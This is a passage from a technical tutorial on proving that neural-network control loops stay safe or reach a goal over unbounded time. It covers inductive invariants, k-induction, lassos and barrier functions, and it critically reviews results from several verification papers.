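Limiting the size of the state does not make the question decidable. The loop could store c as 2⁻ᶜ, which stays between 0 and 1, and halve it instead of adding 1. The construction then needs unlimited precision instead of unlimited size. Real computers limit both, so the question is decidable in principle for a program running on one. But three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which is too many to check one by one.

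If the environment is piecewise linear, a verifier can still solve the n-step program for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This finds a violation of "always safe" whenever one exists, but if the loop is safe, the search never ends. Verifiers therefore look for evidence that covers all later steps at once. The table shows what each kind of evidence can settle if the verifier finds it.

| Evidence | "Always safe" | "Eventually in the goal" |
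|---|---|---|
| Unrolling to a fixed horizon | can refute | can prove |
| Invariant | can prove | can refute |
| k-induction | can prove | can prove |
| Lasso | no use | can refute |

### A set that the loop never leaves

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and is closed under the loop, meaning that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. A trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it, so every state it reaches is safe. Checking that the set is closed requires only one copy of the network.

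In the one-variable loop from the section on unrolling, the controller pushes x towards zero with a limited force. For any x between −1 and 1, the LP for one step bounds the next state between −¾ and ¾. This range lies inside [−1, 1], so a state that starts in [−1, 1] stays there forever.

The true range of the next state is −½ to ½, so the LP is loose. The proof is still valid because the real next states all lie in the relaxation's larger set, which fits inside the invariant.

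The shape of the set matters, however. The system

(p, q) → ((p + q)/√2, (p − q)/√2)

keeps every state at the same distance from the origin, but the corner (1, 1) of the unit square moves to (√2, 0), outside the square. No other upright box works either, apart from the origin itself. The map preserves area, so the image of the box would have to fill the box exactly, and it cannot because it is tilted. The octagon

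|p| ≤ 1, |q| ≤ 1, |p + q| ≤ √2, |p − q| ≤ √2

is an invariant, because each step only exchanges these four constraints with one another.

### Growing an invariant from the starting states

To find an invariant, a verifier can compute the reachable set one step at a time and stop when a new set adds nothing, that is, when

Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

The union on the right is then closed under the loop. This also holds if each set is an over-approximation, although looser sets may never stop growing.

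*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) applies this to networks that choose between a few actions. It describes each set as a union of polyhedra whose faces point in a fixed list of directions, called a template. For each direction, a MILP finds how far the next states extend in that direction. The MILP encodes the ReLUs exactly and encloses non-linear dynamics in a table of intervals.

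Their cruise-control example shows why the directions matter. A car must never hit the car in front, which drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Boxes treat the two positions separately, so they soon include a crash. Octagons record the distance between the cars, but they also record each car's position on the road. The positions grow forever, so every new set contains new states and the search never finishes. A template that records the distance and the speeds but not the positions solves both problems.

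The table gives their results with a limit of 300 seconds per network. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, or 32 for the bouncing ball. The last two columns are averages over the successful proofs.

| Task | Template | Proved safe | Steps until nothing new | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 |
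| Cruise control | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 |
| Cruise control, noisy sensors | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s per step | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s per step | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 |

The method can prove that a network is safe but not that it is unsafe, so the experiment doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the cruise controllers remain safe with noisy sensors. The other 17 networks may be unsafe, or the sets may have been too loose to prove them safe. For the cart-pole, the template leaves out the cart's position, so the proofs cover the pole's angle but not whether the cart stays on its track.

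The printed settings for cruise control also cannot all be right. The following car starts at 36 metres per second, as little as 30 metres behind, and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It needs eight seconds to slow to the other car's speed, during which it gains 32 metres on the car ahead. A crash would therefore be unavoidable from some starting states, so no sound method could have proved 20 controllers safe.

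### Using several steps of history

Some properties are true forever but do not describe a closed set. Consider

(p, q) → (q, p/2)

with p and q starting between −1 and 1, and the property p ≤ 1. Knowing only that p ≤ 1, we cannot exclude q = 5, which would make the next p equal to 5. But if p ≤ 1 holds at two successive steps, then both p and q were at most 1 at the first of them, so p is at most ½ at the third. The property therefore holds at every step as long as it holds at the first two, which unrolling can check.

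This is k-induction with k = 2. In general, the verifier proves that the property holds at the first k steps, and that no sequence of k + 1 states, starting anywhere, satisfies the property in the first k states and violates it in the last. For each check, the verifier looks for a violation by solving an unrolled program, so the check passes if a relaxation of that program has no solution. A solution in the second check does not refute the property, because it may start in a state that the loop never reaches. The verifier then tries a larger k.

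Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use k-induction for "eventually" properties as well. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, looks for k successive states that are all outside the goal, again starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, every trajectory, however long, visits the goal at least once in every k steps.

One test case is Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It takes three statistics for each of its last ten decisions, passes them through a single layer of 48 ReLUs, and raises or lowers the sending rate. The encoding only restricts the statistics to values that indicate good or bad conditions and requires successive inputs to agree on the nine decisions they share, without modeling the internet itself.

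Amir and colleagues proved that if conditions stay excellent, Aurora keeps raising its rate. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. They also proved that if conditions stay poor, Aurora keeps lowering its rate, but this needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. The second program has only 240 ReLUs across five copies of the network, so the size of a single network is clearly not the main obstacle.

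An earlier version of the tool showed that Aurora can lower its rate even in excellent conditions. In whiRL 2.0, a binary search takes a few seconds to bound the size of this wrong decrease. Amir and colleagues call such bounds invariants, but this one describes a single decision rather than a set of states that the loop never leaves.

### Trajectories that return

A lasso is a trajectory that returns to an earlier state. If the system is deterministic, the trajectory then repeats the same cycle forever. If none of the states visited by then is in the goal, the trajectory never reaches it, so "eventually in the goal" is false.

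The one-variable loop has a simple lasso. Starting at ½, x moves to −½ and back to ½, so it never satisfies |x| ≤ 0.1.

A relaxation cannot certify a lasso, because a lasso is a claim that some trajectory exists, and a relaxation contains trajectories that do not. Suppose

s′ = s + ¼ + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s)

with s between −1 and 1. The real state always moves by ¼, but the triangles allow the difference between the two ReLUs to be −¼ at s = 0, as in the earlier example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The relaxed state then stays at 0, a lasso that the real system does not have. Rounding can cause the same error in an exact program. If a solver accepts equations that are off by a millionth, a state that creeps towards the goal by less than that per step appears to stand still.

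Hosseini and colleagues use lassos and invariants for networks with memory. They follow an earlier algorithm for properties without a time limit, from *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023). Their article defines a lasso correctly, but its printed algorithm tests a weaker condition. For each step, the algorithm computes the set of states that trajectories can be in without having reached the goal. It then reports that "eventually" is false if the sets for two different steps share a state.

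The error occurs in a system without a network. The state s starts at 1 or 2, each step gives s′ = s − 1, and the goal is s ≤ −1.

| Step | States outside the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 |

Both sets contain 1, so the algorithm reports that the property is false. But every trajectory reaches −1 within three steps, and none repeats a state. The trajectory that starts at 1 and the one that passes through 1 at the next step are different. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the algorithm with over-approximated sets, but the sets in this example are exact.

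The remedy is to put the whole trajectory into one unrolled program and require xₜ = xₛ for two of its steps. In the example this would require s₀ − 1 = s₀, which has no solution. For a network with memory, the stored values must match too. The version in the conference proceedings still prints the test on sets. If the experiments used it, some of the reported refutations of "eventually" could be wrong. (The code for the group's verifier, *Vern*, is public.)

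Even a correct search for lassos misses some violations. If s′ = s/2 and s starts at 1, the state never reaches the goal s ≤ −1, but it also never repeats, so there is no lasso to find. An invariant can prove this violation. The interval [0, 1] contains the starting state, is closed under the loop and lies outside the goal, so the trajectory can never reach the goal. A relaxation is enough to check these conditions.

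### The cart-pole and pendulum experiments

Hosseini and colleagues tested "always" on three cart-pole controllers with memory. The formula requires the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle to satisfy θ ≤ ε. They grew one set from the starting states, as Bacci and colleagues do, and shrank another from the set of all states. They searched up to nine steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

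| Recurrent layers | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 neurons | violated at step 2 (2.7 s) | violated at step 1 (2.3 s) | violated at step 1 (2.0 s) | violated at step 1 (2.3 s) |
| One of 32 neurons | proved (41 s) | time limit | stopped at step 8, no invariant (7,571 s) | time limit |
| Two of 16 neurons | proved (9.8 s) | proved (5.3 s) | proved (9.3 s) | proved (11.7 s) |

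All these answers needed the MILP. The two-layer controller was the easiest to prove safe, so a deeper network was not harder to verify in this case.

Some of the entries conflict. A pole that always stays within π/40 also stays within π/20, but for the 32-neuron controller the search proved the π/40 property and stopped at step 8 on the π/20 property. The printed algorithm stops this way only after a violation. The smallest controller is listed as exceeding π/10 at step 1 but π/40 only at step 2. Reversing the order of the four angles would remove both conflicts, so the column headings may be reversed. The printed formula also limits the angle on only one side, so it does not rule out a fall to the other side.

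For the pendulum, the property is that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is fully upright. The search went up to 20 steps. The table gives the time and the step at which each search ended.

| Recurrent layers | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 neurons | 60 s, step 15 | 32 s, step 13 | 86 s, step 19 | 183 s, step 20 |
| One of 20 neurons | 2,156 s, step 19 | 6,903 s, step 20 | 5,314 s, step 20 | 6,012 s, step 20 |
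| Two of 10 neurons | 8,626 s, step 18 | time limit | time limit | time limit |

Five of the 12 searches ended before the maximum depth. The other seven reached it or ran out of time, so up to seven cases are undecided. Propagation alone settled none of the 12. Hosseini and colleagues say the smallest controller performed worst.

In both tasks, piecewise linear functions replace the trigonometric ones, as in the lunar lander experiment. The replacement matters more when there is no time limit, because even a small approximation error can put the real state outside an invariant that is too tight.

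### Barrier functions

Templates restrict an invariant to flat faces in directions that someone has chosen in advance. A barrier function B instead describes the invariant as the set of states where B(x) ≥ 0, and B can be a second neural network that training shapes to fit the problem. If F(x) is the state that follows x, the conditions are

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
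- B(F(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0

For the one-variable loop, B(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) describes the invariant [−1, 1]. Each condition covers at most one step. If the environment and B are also made of ReLUs, the last condition is an ordinary verification question about one copy of the loop with B attached to its input and output. Because the verifier checks B, the training that produced it need not be reliable.

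A similar certificate can prove that a system eventually reaches a goal. If a function V is never negative and falls by at least d > 0 at each step outside the goal, a trajectory starting at x₀ reaches the goal within V(x₀)/d steps.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check barrier functions for systems that change continuously. Instead of a next state, they use the rate at which B changes along a trajectory, and require

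dB/dt ≥ −αB

for some α > 0. B can then shrink towards zero but cannot become negative, since it is always at least B(x₀)e⁻ᵅᵗ.

The rate dB/dt multiplies the gradient of B by the system's velocity, and ordinary bound propagation handles neither gradients nor products. Vertovec and colleagues extend it to compute linear bounds on the gradient. For a product gv with g ≥ g₀ and v ≥ v₀, they use the fact that (g − g₀)(v − v₀) is never negative, so

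gv ≥ g₀v + v₀g − g₀v₀

They cover the state space with triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and compute bounds on each. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the conditions on a triangle, they split it in two across its longest edge and compute bounds on each half.

Their code supports ReLUs, but their experiments use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, because it gave the largest invariants. They used a desktop computer with an older GPU to prove that all six of their barrier functions are valid. The table compares their times with those of dReal, the general solver for nonlinear constraints.

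| Hidden layers of B | Regions examined | Linear bounds (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | time limit |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | time limit |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | no figure |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | no figure |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal in the cases where dReal finished. The slowest proof was for one of the smaller networks, because that proof needed three million regions. Dividing the state space into regions takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows, as input splitting does for single networks.

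In problems with a control input, these proofs show that at every state in the invariant some permitted control satisfies the condition, but not that a particular trained controller outputs one. To prove this for the controller, a verifier has to evaluate the condition with the controller's output instead of the best available control.
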